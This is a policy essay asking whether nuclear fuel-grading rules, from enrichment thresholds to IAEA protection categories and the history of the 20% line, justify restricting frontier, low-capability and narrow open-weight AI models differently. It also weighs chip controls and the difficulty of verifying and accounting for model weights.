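# Reactor fuel and open-weight AI models: does nuclear barrier reasoning justify restricting some classes of model more than others?

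## Reactor fuel, enrichment and open model weights

Governments and international inspectors apply different rules to different kinds of uranium. Fuel for an ordinary power station is transported and stored under fairly light protection, because anyone who took it would still have to complete a long and difficult industrial step to get material for a weapon. The rules are far stricter for uranium much richer in its readily fissile isotope, because it needs no such step. A proliferation barrier is a step that is hard, slow, costly or visible enough to keep most actors from a weapon, and much of nuclear policy consists of keeping such barriers in place.

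AI policy has a similar-looking problem with open-weight models, whose developers have published the learned parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Some of these models may help a person do serious harm, while others add little or nothing, and a developer cannot take back a model after publishing it. If nuclear regulators grade materials by how much work remains to turn them into a weapon, AI regulators might grade models in the same way.

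### Enrichment and the job of a moderator

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily when a neutron strikes it. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady and draws off the heat. Enrichment is the share of uranium-235 in a batch of uranium. In its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, also uses the word for the industrial process that raises this share.

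The IAEA's main dividing line for enriched uranium is 20%. Enriched uranium below that level is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at or above it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), which governments treat as directly usable in weapons. Most commercial power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%. Fuel at that level cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, as Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, and few countries have the plants to enrich it further. LEU enriched to between 10 and 20% is usually called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), though Utah NLIC, a US state body, starts HALEU at 5%. Kemp and colleagues dispute the 20% line and put the practical limit for weapons lower.

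The share of uranium-235 that a reactor's fuel needs depends largely on how fast the neutrons are moving. A neutron leaves a splitting nucleus with an energy of around one million electronvolts. A moderator, which is a material such as water or graphite, slows neutrons through repeated collisions until their energy is about 0.025 electronvolts, some forty million times less. Uranium-235 splits more readily with slow neutrons, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Full-Text Glossary*. A moderated reactor can therefore sustain a chain reaction even though only a few atoms in every hundred are uranium-235.

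Whether reactor fuel needs enrichment depends on the moderator. Hydrogen nuclei weigh almost the same as neutrons, so a neutron loses much of its speed in a single collision in ordinary water. But hydrogen also absorbs some of the neutrons, which is why ordinary water suits only enriched fuel, according to DoITPoMS, a British university teaching site. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms already carry an extra neutron, absorbs far fewer. La Radioactivité's *Slowing fast neutrons without capturing them* cites the Canadian CANDU design as a heavy-water reactor that runs on natural uranium. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, also ran on natural uranium, with graphite as the moderator. Ordinary water became practical only once enriched fuel was available, and it is now the usual moderator.

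A fast reactor has no moderator. The US National Academies' *Potential Merits and Viability of Advanced Nuclear Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles* (2023) gives two reasons why such a reactor needs more enriched fuel: a fast neutron is much less likely than a slow one to split a uranium-235 nucleus, and the surrounding uranium-238 captures some of the fast neutrons before they can split anything. A higher share of uranium-235 makes up for both losses. The National Academies committee concludes that fast reactors running on uranium-235 will need at least HALEU.

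Fast reactors are attractive partly because they can turn uranium-238 into fuel. When a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays, and plutonium-239 is fissile. The conversion ratio is the amount of fissile material a reactor produces divided by the amount it consumes. A fast reactor can be either a breeder, with a ratio above 1, or a burner, with a ratio below 1.

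### Reactor type and fuel grade are separate questions

The record does not support the generalization that moderated reactors use low-enriched fuel and pose little weapons risk, while fast reactors use weapons-grade fuel and are dangerous.

Fast reactors have never required HEU. Engineers originally designed them for plutonium, which releases more neutrons per fission. Natrium, a sodium-cooled fast reactor from the American company TerraPower and its partner GE Hitachi, is to use HALEU. Fuel can also vary within one design, as it can in China's CFR-600 reactors, two fast breeders at Xiapu in Fujian province. *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the first unit began with HEU from Russia and that a 2019 contract covers HEU fuel for seven years. The wider agreement between the two governments also allows a mixture of uranium and plutonium,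 and China has built a domestic plant that could make such fuel. Changing the fuel would change what a thief or a diverting government could get from the site, even though the reactor would still be a fast reactor.

Moderated reactors have used HEU too. Most research reactors built up to the late 1970s were designed to use it, in some cases at 93% enrichment, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). These small reactors supply neutrons for research and for making medical isotopes. One of them, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is moderated by ordinary water. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gave its fuel's enrichment as 93% when listing it among the US research reactors awaiting conversion to LEU. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) counted 74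 civilian research reactors worldwide that used HEU or planned to, after 28 others had closed or converted since 2009.

Both fast and moderated reactors can use HALEU. The National Academies' *Advanced Reactor Technologies* (2023) includes among the designs that use it Natrium, a fast reactor, and two moderated reactors, X-energy's Xe-100 and Kairos's Hermes. Moderated reactors like these use HALEU for a different reason than fast reactors do. Their designers choose richer fuel largely because it lets the reactor run longer and get more energy from each load, at most two to three times as much per tonne as today's fleet. Kemp and colleagues point out that some very small reactors could not start without HALEU because they lose so many neutrons.

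| Fuel | Moderated reactors | Fast reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% uranium-235 | CANDU | None (too little uranium-235) |
| LEU at 3 to 5% | Most commercial power reactors | None (too little uranium-235) |
| HALEU, 10 to 20% | Xe-100, Hermes | Natrium |
| HEU, 20% and above | MIT research reactor | First CFR-600 unit |
| Uranium-plutonium mixture | Some power reactors that recycle plutonium | CFR-600, as a later option |

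Even within one reactor type, the required enrichment is partly a design decision. The FRM II research reactor in Munich runs on HEU, and its operator is working with the French manufacturer Framatome on a replacement fuel enriched to below 20%. The new fuel packs more uranium into the same volume, so the core still holds enough uranium-235 at the lower enrichment. They plan to test it under irradiation in 2028. *Assessment of Deep Burnup HALEU Fuel Impact and Requirements* (2025) reports that a larger core and denser fuel can also lower the required enrichment in fast reactors. Both changes have drawbacks, and conversion can take years. Framatome and the operator have been working on the FRM II conversion since 2019.

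Every reactor with uranium fuel also makes some plutonium, because the fuel contains uranium-238. This includes the moderated reactors that run on the least enriched fuel. The plutonium is mixed with intensely radioactive waste in the spent fuel, so a holder would have to separate it first. But a reactor that burns natural uranium still offers a path to weapons material that requires no enrichment. Assessing a reactor therefore requires considering separately what the fresh fuel would give its holder and what the reactor will produce, since neither can be determined just from whether the reactor is moderated or fast.

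### What an open release hands over

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by calculating with a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Training sets the weights by exposing the model to an enormous number of examples. The weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who has those files, the right software and enough computing power has a working copy of the model.

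Many developers keep their model weights private. Users type into a website or send requests through a programming interface, and the model runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account, or correct a fault for every user at once. According to a 2024 report on open-weight models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), three things change when a developer publishes the weights instead.

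Users can train the model further on new material, shrink it to fit cheaper hardware or merge it with other models. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and modifying one takes far less money, skill and computing power. Users can also run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. This suits a hospital or a bank that must keep its data private. Finally, the developer loses control over copies. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party can shut the exchange down.

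Release is irreversible because the developer loses control over copies of the model. Websites that host models can delete a file, which is a significant obstacle to casual misusers according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but a determined person can still obtain a copy that somebody else has saved or reposted. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Authorities have a little more control over the largest models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres, where authorities can serve legal demands on the operator. A model that fits on a personal computer can run without such an operator.

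Developers also lose control of a model's safeguards when they publish its weights. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove this training much more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, so the concern is with the few who have both. Developers have begun to use techniques meant to make safeguards harder to remove. OpenAI used some of them in its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that even versions deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. It is still uncertain how well these techniques work against real attackers, and it would be unwise to treat a published model's refusals as a lasting barrier.

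None of this makes open release a mistake. Researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways that a closed one does not permit, so they are more likely to find its flaws. Small companies and poorer countries can use systems they could not afford to train, and local developers have adapted models to languages that the original developers neglected. Governments similarly tolerate the spread of reactor fuel because people want electricity and medical isotopes.

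"Open-weight" is also a narrower term than "open source". Developers often publish the weights but hold back the training data and training code, and some attach licences that forbid certain uses, though these can be hard to enforce. The difference matters little to someone who wants to misuse a model, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify it.

### Three classes of model

Proposals to treat some releases more strictly than others need a way to sort them. A rough sorting uses three classes.

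A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic's newest Claude models are current examples, and Anthropic keeps their weights private. Openly released models have come close to the frontier, though. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, the model performed about as well on several tests as o1, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

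A low-capability model is also general-purpose but well below the frontier, and it is often small enough to run on ordinary hardware. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in August 2025 that can run on a good laptop.

A narrow model is built for a single domain, whatever its size. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released one such model, Evo 2, with open weights. It was trained on the genomes of many species and can predict the effects of mutations or generate new DNA sequences, but it cannot hold a conversation or write a program. Yet its largest version has about 40 billion parameters, roughly twice as many as gpt-oss-20b.

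One weakness of this sorting is that it mixes purpose with capability. "Narrow" describes what a model is for, while "frontier" and "low-capability" describe how capable it is, much as "fast" describes a reactor and "HEU" describes a fuel. A narrow model may be weak or the best in the world at its one task, and the class doesn't distinguish between the two. The two general-purpose classes also shift with time. Uranium enriched to 4% stays at 4%, but a model's class can change even when its weights don't. R1 was near the frontier when DeepSeek released it and has since fallen well behind.

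### From graded materials to graded models

The case for restricting some models more than others rests more on the principle behind the nuclear rules than on any resemblance between uranium and software. The IAEA divides nuclear material into two kinds. Direct-use material, such as HEU and plutonium, can be made into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation. Indirect-use material, which includes natural uranium and all LEU, must go through one of those processes first. The agency bases its deadlines for detecting a diversion on how long the holder would need to convert the material, so inspectors have to act sooner when less work remains.

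The grading continues below the 20% line. According to the National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023), HALEU in the quantities that power reactors would use needs stricter physical protection than ordinary LEU because it is more attractive to someone who wants a weapon. For some purposes, the IAEA also counts uranium in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram at 20% counts for 25 times as much as a kilogram at 4%. Ordinary LEU remains under safeguards, with lighter duties.

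The argument for AI starts from the premise that regulators rightly control a class of nuclear material more tightly when its holder has less work left to make a weapon. Classes of open-weight model plausibly differ in the same way, because one model may leave a would-be attacker with nearly all the difficult work still to do while another removes a large part of it. A class that leaves a misuser less work should therefore face tighter control. Nobody can recall weights after release, so any difference in treatment has to come beforehand. Even if no model is as dangerous as a bomb, the argument holds as long as the remaining work differs between classes, someone can measure the difference well enough to act on it, and the control adds to that work.

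Each of those conditions could fail, and a regulator who takes the argument seriously has a series of judgments to make:

1. Does the comparison fit? The work that remains after a download may be nothing like the work of enriching uranium.
2. How did nuclear regulators arrive at the 20% line, and is their method one to copy?
3. What should a threshold for AI models measure, and where on that measure should it fall? Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is one candidate, and performance on tests of dangerous skills is another.
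4. How much does a release add for a misuser, over and above what existing models and other sources already provide?
5. Which routes avoid the threshold? A misuser may find a substitute, meaning another model or source that gives much the same capability, just as plutonium from a natural-uranium reactor avoids enrichment.
6. Whom would a restriction delay, and for how long? A lone amateur and a well-funded state are unlikely to lose the same amount of time.
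7. Which form of control does the law permit, and who could enforce it?

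## Testing whether the nuclear comparison fits

Regulators can grade uranium by how much work remains only because of certain facts about uranium. Anyone who wants to borrow the method for AI has to show that similar facts hold for model weights. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Scarce input: nobody can make the dangerous item without something that few actors can get.
2. Measurable grade: an inspector can measure how close an item is to dangerous use.
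3. Gap between civil and military use: most peaceful users can do their work with items well below the dangerous grade.
4. Controllable transfer: items change hands in ways that an authority can notice, record and stop.

Scarcity and controllable transfer make a restriction effective, because anyone the authorities refuse can't easily make the item or get it elsewhere. A measurable grade lets officials apply the restriction consistently, and the gap limits the burden on people with peaceful purposes. If one premise fails, the comparison may therefore still partly hold. Without the gap, for example, a restriction could still work but would burden legitimate users more.

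How closely the two technologies must match depends on what the comparison is for. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many need little similarity between the two. Some borrow concepts for describing rivalry between states. Others take warnings from nuclear policies that failed, or cite the radical 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy as a precedent for bold proposals now. Copying a nuclear policy directly requires a much closer match. Grading open models the way regulators grade uranium comes close to direct copying, so the differences between the technologies matter here.

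### Proposals that treat AI like nuclear material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives one of the most detailed versions of the comparison. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They believe rival powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, and their chapter on non-proliferation sets out ways to do this. Their main goal for hardware is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and their recipient, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also report their location and shut down if someone moved them across a forbidden border.

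In the same chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues compare model weights to instructions for making a biological weapon, which governments protect by secrecy and by vetting the people who see them. Once published, they write, weights that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction are "irreversibly proliferated". They think such a release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use what they get. They propose an international ban on releasing weights above certain capability thresholds, for example those of a model as capable as an expert virologist, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. Even prominent advocates of the nuclear comparison, then, apply the uranium rules to chips but base their proposed rule for open release on biological weapons controls.

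They also do not recommend nuclear-style licensing for developers. They argue that good practice in AI safeguards can change every year and that most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible when someone maliciously uses its model to cause serious harm, so that the developer has a reason to keep improving its safeguards. They expect non-proliferation only to give societies time to become more resilient.

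Other proposals would copy the nuclear inspection agency, the IAEA. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world could set up a similar body to coordinate AI regulation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). His example, as reported in QOSHE's *OpenAI’s Altman* (2026), was the prospect of extremely capable open-source biology models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency and, later, an agreement on secure chips to reinforce it. Under this plan, governments need not commit to either soon, because existing export controls on chips keep the option open.

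Political leaders have since moved in the same direction. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of some 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, but they did not specify any thresholds. The United States and China did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the end of 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

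Researchers are more doubtful about the institution than these leaders are. Those whose work Hatz reviewed point out that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, that private companies lead AI development, and that AI changes faster than an international body can respond. Governments also share no view of the danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Most of these objections concern whether states would agree and act. Even an agency that overcame them all would need something to inspect, and whether it would have anything depends on the four premises.

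### Scarce chips and plentiful copies

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares the production of AI models with that of enriched uranium, step by step. Uranium ore is processed into a concentrate called yellowcake and then enriched. Manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, one of the machines that enrich uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Models below some level of capability correspond to low-enriched uranium, and those above it to highly enriched uranium.

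Supporters of the comparison have good evidence that chips matter. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation above 95% between the computing power put into a model and its scores on standard tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nuclear material and advanced chips are both expensive, countable and made through a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments places to intervene. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject most of the comparison but accept this part. They estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

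Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, two security scholars, disagree in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), arguing that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that a supplier can reliably keep from others. They acknowledge that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single supplier, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the chips a developer already has. On this view, export controls give the controlling country time before others catch up.

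Their contrast makes the nuclear side look simpler than it is. They write that a chain reaction requires plutonium or enriched uranium, but CANDU reactors can run on unenriched uranium. Nuclear material is scarce in large part because enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and skill, and advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason. The smuggling shows that the controls leak, but also that the chips are not freely available. The point about algorithms is a stronger objection to the nuclear comparison, because a control that keeps a capability scarce this year may fail once the same capability takes far fewer chips.

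A bigger problem for open-weight models is that even perfect chip controls would limit who can train a model but do very little to limit who can download one. A person can run gpt-oss-20b on a laptop without owning any of the chips OpenAI used to train it. The largest models still need expensive hardware to run, so chip scarcity limits their use somewhat, but renting computing power for a few hours is far easier than training a frontier model.

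### Grading a model

Enrichment is a physical property of a batch of uranium. Competent laboratories that sample the same batch should measure nearly the same enrichment, and it will not rise in storage. A regulator can therefore write an enrichment limit into a rule and expect it to mean the same thing in every country.

Capability has no equivalent single number. One model may do better than another on questions about viruses and worse at finding flaws in software, so their ranking depends on which danger a regulator is assessing. A regulator could not run most tests for general-purpose models on a narrow model such as Evo 2. Nuclear regulators face a mild version of this problem because they need separate categories for uranium and plutonium, but they can classify uranium mostly on one scale.

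The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model. Users can retrain a published model after the test, which Klyman and Piliero note is cheap. A release-day test is therefore best read as a lower limit on what users will eventually get from the model, whereas an enrichment measurement describes the material the holder has.

Rough grading may still be possible. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test whether AI systems could help non-experts make weapons or make the work much easier for experts. They think people can run these tests by hand, and that governments have to be involved because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Such tests could separate a model that gives almost no help from one that gives a great deal, even if they could not reliably rank two similar models. Chips are easier to measure, since an inspector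 can count them and knows what each type can do, but a chip count doesn't directly measure how dangerous the resulting model is.

### Peaceful and harmful uses of the same model

Klyman and Piliero argue that non-proliferation is much easier because civil and military nuclear programmes are sharply distinct, and that AI has no comparable distinction. A country can generate nuclear electricity without ever enriching uranium to weapons grade or separating plutonium. The United States has used this in nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries. Its partners can receive fuel for light-water reactors (those moderated and cooled by ordinary water) on the understanding that they will not enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors. The arrangement works because partners give up very little electricity by accepting it.

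They find no narrow capability or "mode" that separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a poison, and one that writes a company's mass emails could also write disinformation. A regulator who removed the dangerous ability would also remove some of the useful ability.

They overstate how clearly civilian and weapons uses of nuclear technology are separated. They describe weapons-grade enrichment and plutonium separation as having no peaceful purpose, yet some civilian research reactors run on weapons-grade uranium and some power reactors recycle plutonium. Part of the gap between civilian and weapons uses exists because governments paid to convert research reactors to less enriched fuel. Still, most nuclear electricity comes from fuel enriched far below the 20% line, and AI has no gap that wide.

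For particular dangers, though, a general-purpose model may have a usable gap between what its legitimate users need and what makes it dangerous. A hospital that summarises patient records or a shop that answers customers' questions does not need a model with expert knowledge of dangerous viruses, and would lose little if the developer left that knowledge out. The gap is much smaller in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to repair takes nearly the same skill as finding one to exploit. Narrow biological models may be the hardest case, because their legitimate users are often researchers who need the sensitive capability, so a restriction falls on the people the model was made for.

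A developer that keeps its weights private can create a gap between what approved users and ordinary users can do with the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies verify the identity of virologists who need sensitive capabilities, grant them access and withdraw it from anyone who abuses it. Ordinary users would get a more restricted service. Publishing the weights removes this option because everyone can then download the same file.

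Kahn and Horowitz argue more broadly in the AI Frontiers article that a rule modelled on nuclear controls would burden far more peaceful activity if applied to AI. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are the technology's most geopolitically important use, whereas AI is useful across the whole economy. They add that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet no one regulates advanced degrees like weapons. This example isn't decisive, because a degree takes years and universities know who their students are, while anyone can download an open-weight model in an afternoon. But it does show that some contribution to weapons work is not enough to justify a restriction. Whether a restriction is justified also depends on the size of the contribution and the burden of preventing it.

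### Lines on a continuous scale

The AI Frontiers article also objects that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. If there is no point at which a model becomes a weapon, a rule that treats models on either side of a line very differently may seem arbitrary.

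The objection compares AI with finished weapons, but the fuel rules cover material at various distances from a weapon. The hazard of that material is also graded, as the IAEA's effective kilograms and the extra protection for HALEU reflect. Speed limits also set a fixed line on a graded hazard. Crashes get worse as cars go faster, with no sudden physical change at the limit, but a fixed number is easier to enforce than an instruction to drive sensibly.

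A graded rule can therefore work without a natural break, provided that a higher reading on its scale usually means more danger and that the top and bottom differ enough to justify different treatment. Without a break, though, developers will have a reason to aim for just below the line, and two nearly identical models may fall under different rules. Several tiers with moderate steps between them would reduce both problems but require more administration. The main difficulty for AI is that capability provides only a rough scale of this kind, and a separate one for each danger.

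### Accounting for things that can be copied

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains that IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material at civil sites has not gone to military use. Much of the work is accounting. An operator declares how much material it started with, how much arrived and how much left, and inspectors compare the result with what is there. If a thief takes ten kilograms, the site will be ten kilograms short, so inspectors can learn that something is wrong without seeing the theft.

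Inspectors could keep similar accounts for chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a state might get advanced chips to a secret site. It could under-report what its factories produce, run undeclared machines or factories, or divert chips from data centres, shipments or sites that are supposed to destroy them. Each route has a possible check. For example, instruments on the chip-making machines would record output, and a compulsory storage period would make chips hardly worth stealing by the time they were sent for destruction.

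The accounts would be less reliable than those for uranium, because chips give off no radiation and hidden ones are therefore harder to find. Large data centres are easy to see, though. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* shows Amazon's 960-megawatt campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it and notes that inspectors could monitor either one.

Accounting doesn't work for weights because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer's inventory is as complete after a theft as before it. The copy costs almost nothing, and running it doesn't use it up, whereas a reactor consumes its fuel. Klyman and Piliero draw the same contrast for transfers between countries, arguing that intelligence agencies can notice a shipment of reactors, fuel or centrifuges, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

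In *Open-Source Nukes*, legal scholar Karl Muth distinguishes two ways of keeping a dangerous technology from others: scarcity, which limits the ingredients, and secrecy, which hides the knowledge. He argues that the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material have always been the main protection against nuclear weapons, since knowledge spreads a little further every year. Enrichment rules rely on scarcity, but protecting model weights depends on secrecy, which is the weaker protection on Muth's account.

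Model weights are easier to keep secret than most knowledge, however. A physicist can carry an idea out of a laboratory in memory, but no one can memorise billions of numbers, and a rival recreating a frontier model independently has to pay to train it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose security strong enough to keep weights from well-funded terrorist groups and ideological insiders, but consider protection against the most capable states implausible. This applies only while the developer wants to keep the weights private. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which compares chips to centrifuges, finds no obvious nuclear parallel to a developer giving the product away.

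### Moving the comparison from weights to chips

One reply to these objections is that critics have compared the wrong things. If chips are the counterpart of fissile material, weights are closer to a finished product, which wouldn't be expected to behave like its raw material. This reply preserves much of the comparison, because two of the four premises fit chips reasonably well but fail for published weights, as the table shows.

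| Premise | Advanced chips | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Holds, though smuggling and better algorithms weaken it | Fails, since a download needs none of the chips used in training |
| Measurable grade | Holds for quantity and type of chip | Holds roughly, one danger at a time |
| Gap between civil and military use | Fails, since the same chips can train harmless and harmful models | Fails in general, though some dangers leave a partial gap |
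| Controllable transfer | Holds, with leaks | Fails |

But the reply also addresses a different question, because a regime for chips governs who can train a powerful model, while open release concerns what a developer may do with a model it has already trained. Anyone who holds that model can also copy it without limit, which is not possible with reactor fuel or a warhead. A pathogen that reproduces itself is a better match, which may be why *Superintelligence Strategy* turns to the Biological Weapons Convention when it discusses open weights.

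The scarcity of chips still helps indirectly, by making a release rule easier to enforce for frontier models. Few organisations can train one, so the rule would have to bind only a small number of identifiable companies, and officials could reach them before publication. Enforcement would be harder for low-capability models, which many more groups can train, and for narrow models that need only modest computing power. But scarcity doesn't show that frontier models are the most dangerous class, and a regulator who restricted them simply because their developers were easy to find would be ignoring the reason for grading restrictions.

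The principle of stricter treatment where less work remains carries over to model weights, as does a rough way of measuring that work. The inspections and accounts that support the principle in nuclear policy do not carry over, which affects how a regulator should think about mistakes. A government can apply tighter uranium rules to material already in store, but lowering a threshold for AI models can affect only those that nobody has published yet. A regulator therefore cannot reverse a release it wrongly allowed, whereas it can later allow the release of a model it wrongly held back, although the people who would have used that model go without it in the meantime.

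## How the 20% enrichment line was drawn and why it is disputed

When the US government first adopted the 20% enrichment limit in 1954, it also limited how much uranium any one country could hold. Officials later dropped the quantity limit but kept the enrichment limit. Much of the current argument over HALEU, fuel enriched to between 10 and 20%, is about whether the enrichment limit still makes sense without the quantity limit.

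### The export rule of 1954

After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations, the United States began exporting research reactors. More highly enriched fuel allows a smaller core and a more intense supply of neutrons, so designers wanted the highest enrichment possible. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear programme, had to decide how enriched the exported fuel could be without giving other countries the means to make a bomb.

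As Kemp and colleagues recount, the AEC drew on studies by its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and concluded that nobody could make a weapon from any amount of fuel enriched below 10%. Fuel between 10 and 20% was of "weapon significance", meaning that a country with enough of it could make a weapon. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, describes the rule that an AEC official, Lawrence Hafstad, recommended in response. The United States would export nothing above 20%, and would export fuel between 10 and 20% only while the receiving country's total stayed under a cap, which tightened as enrichment rose.

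The AEC could have set the limit at 10% and done without a cap. It chose 20% partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would have cost more. The 20% limit was therefore a compromise between security and cost, and by the AEC's own reasoning it was safe only with the cap.

### How the limit on quantity disappeared

The first exports followed Hafstad's advice, but the superpowers soon found research reactors useful for winning allies. According to IPFM, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied reactors fuelled with uranium enriched above 90% to about forty countries without nuclear weapons. The 20% limit returned for new exports after India's first nuclear test, in 1974, but the cap on quantity did not.

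Inside the United States, the AEC was also writing security rules for uranium held by companies and universities. A study in the mid-1960s led it to exempt uranium enriched below 20%, in any quantity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating civil nuclear sites, adopted the same line in its 1979 rule on physical protection. In 1980, the IAEA's first safeguards glossary also classed uranium at 20% and above as direct-use material, according to the physicist Edwin Lyman, quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). Lyman works at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and is one of Kemp's co-authors.

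The AEC's and NRC's reasons for setting aside the 1954 finding are unclear because the details are still classified. Kemp and colleagues offer a partial explanation. HALEU was rare and found mainly in research reactors, each of which held too little to be useful to a bomb-maker. A thief would have had to rob several at about the same time, which regulators thought implausible. The industry representatives who advised the AEC also expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, a much more attractive bomb material. If plutonium was going to be in widespread commercial use, a little HALEU would hardly add to the danger. But uranium turned out to be plentiful and cheap, and the expected shift to plutonium did not happen.

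This explanation is partly guesswork by critics of the present line, but it fits the sequence of rules. Regulators seem to have replaced a written limit on quantity with an assumption about quantity. The assumption was a good one while HALEU stayed in research reactors, but because it was not part of the rule, the rule would not change if the assumption stopped being true.

### Enrichment, quantity and form

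Today's rules are more graded than a single line at 20%. Governments use two separate systems. IAEA safeguards are aimed at states that might divert their own material. Physical protection, such as guards, barriers and staff vetting, is meant to stop thieves and saboteurs, and each state is responsible for its own. An international convention sets duties for physical protection, but the National Academies committee points out that it has no binding provisions for inspection or enforcement.

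For physical protection, the IAEA recommends sorting nuclear material into three categories, and the NRC uses a similar scheme. Category I has the strictest requirements. A batch's category depends on its enrichment, its quantity and its form. Small amounts of HEU can fall into Category II or III, but for uranium below 20% there is a ceiling that no quantity can exceed:

| Fresh uranium fuel | Strictest category it can reach, in any quantity |
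|---|---|
| 20% and above | Category I |
| 10% to just under 20% | Category II |
| Above natural but under 10% | Category III |

The AEC's old 10% boundary reappears here, so regulators never stopped distinguishing HALEU from ordinary reactor fuel. But they no longer set an amount above which HALEU counts as weapons material.

Security requirements are much stricter for Category I than for Category II. An American site with Category I material must be able to defeat a "design basis threat" for theft, which is an official description of the attackers its defences have to withstand. The NRC sets this threat higher than the one it uses for sabotage. Sites in Categories II and III don't have to meet the theft standard. According to Kemp and colleagues, Category I protection has to prevent a theft, while Category II protection has to detect one early. When the National Academies committee reported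 in 2023, only two NRC-licensed sites were in Category I, and both made HEU fuel for the Navy. Fresh fuel enriched below 10% is in Category III, and its transport rules are mostly administrative requirements, such as giving advance notice of a shipment and confirming that it arrived.

Form matters mainly because of radiation. The IAEA scheme allows some spent fuel to drop one category while it is too radioactive to handle safely. But the radiation fades over decades, and the National Academies committee warns that the traditional radiation standard may already be too low to deter a thief. American agencies also disagree about dilution. The Department of Energy (DOE) lowers its rating for plutonium that is diluted in another material and hard to separate from it, but the NRC does not.

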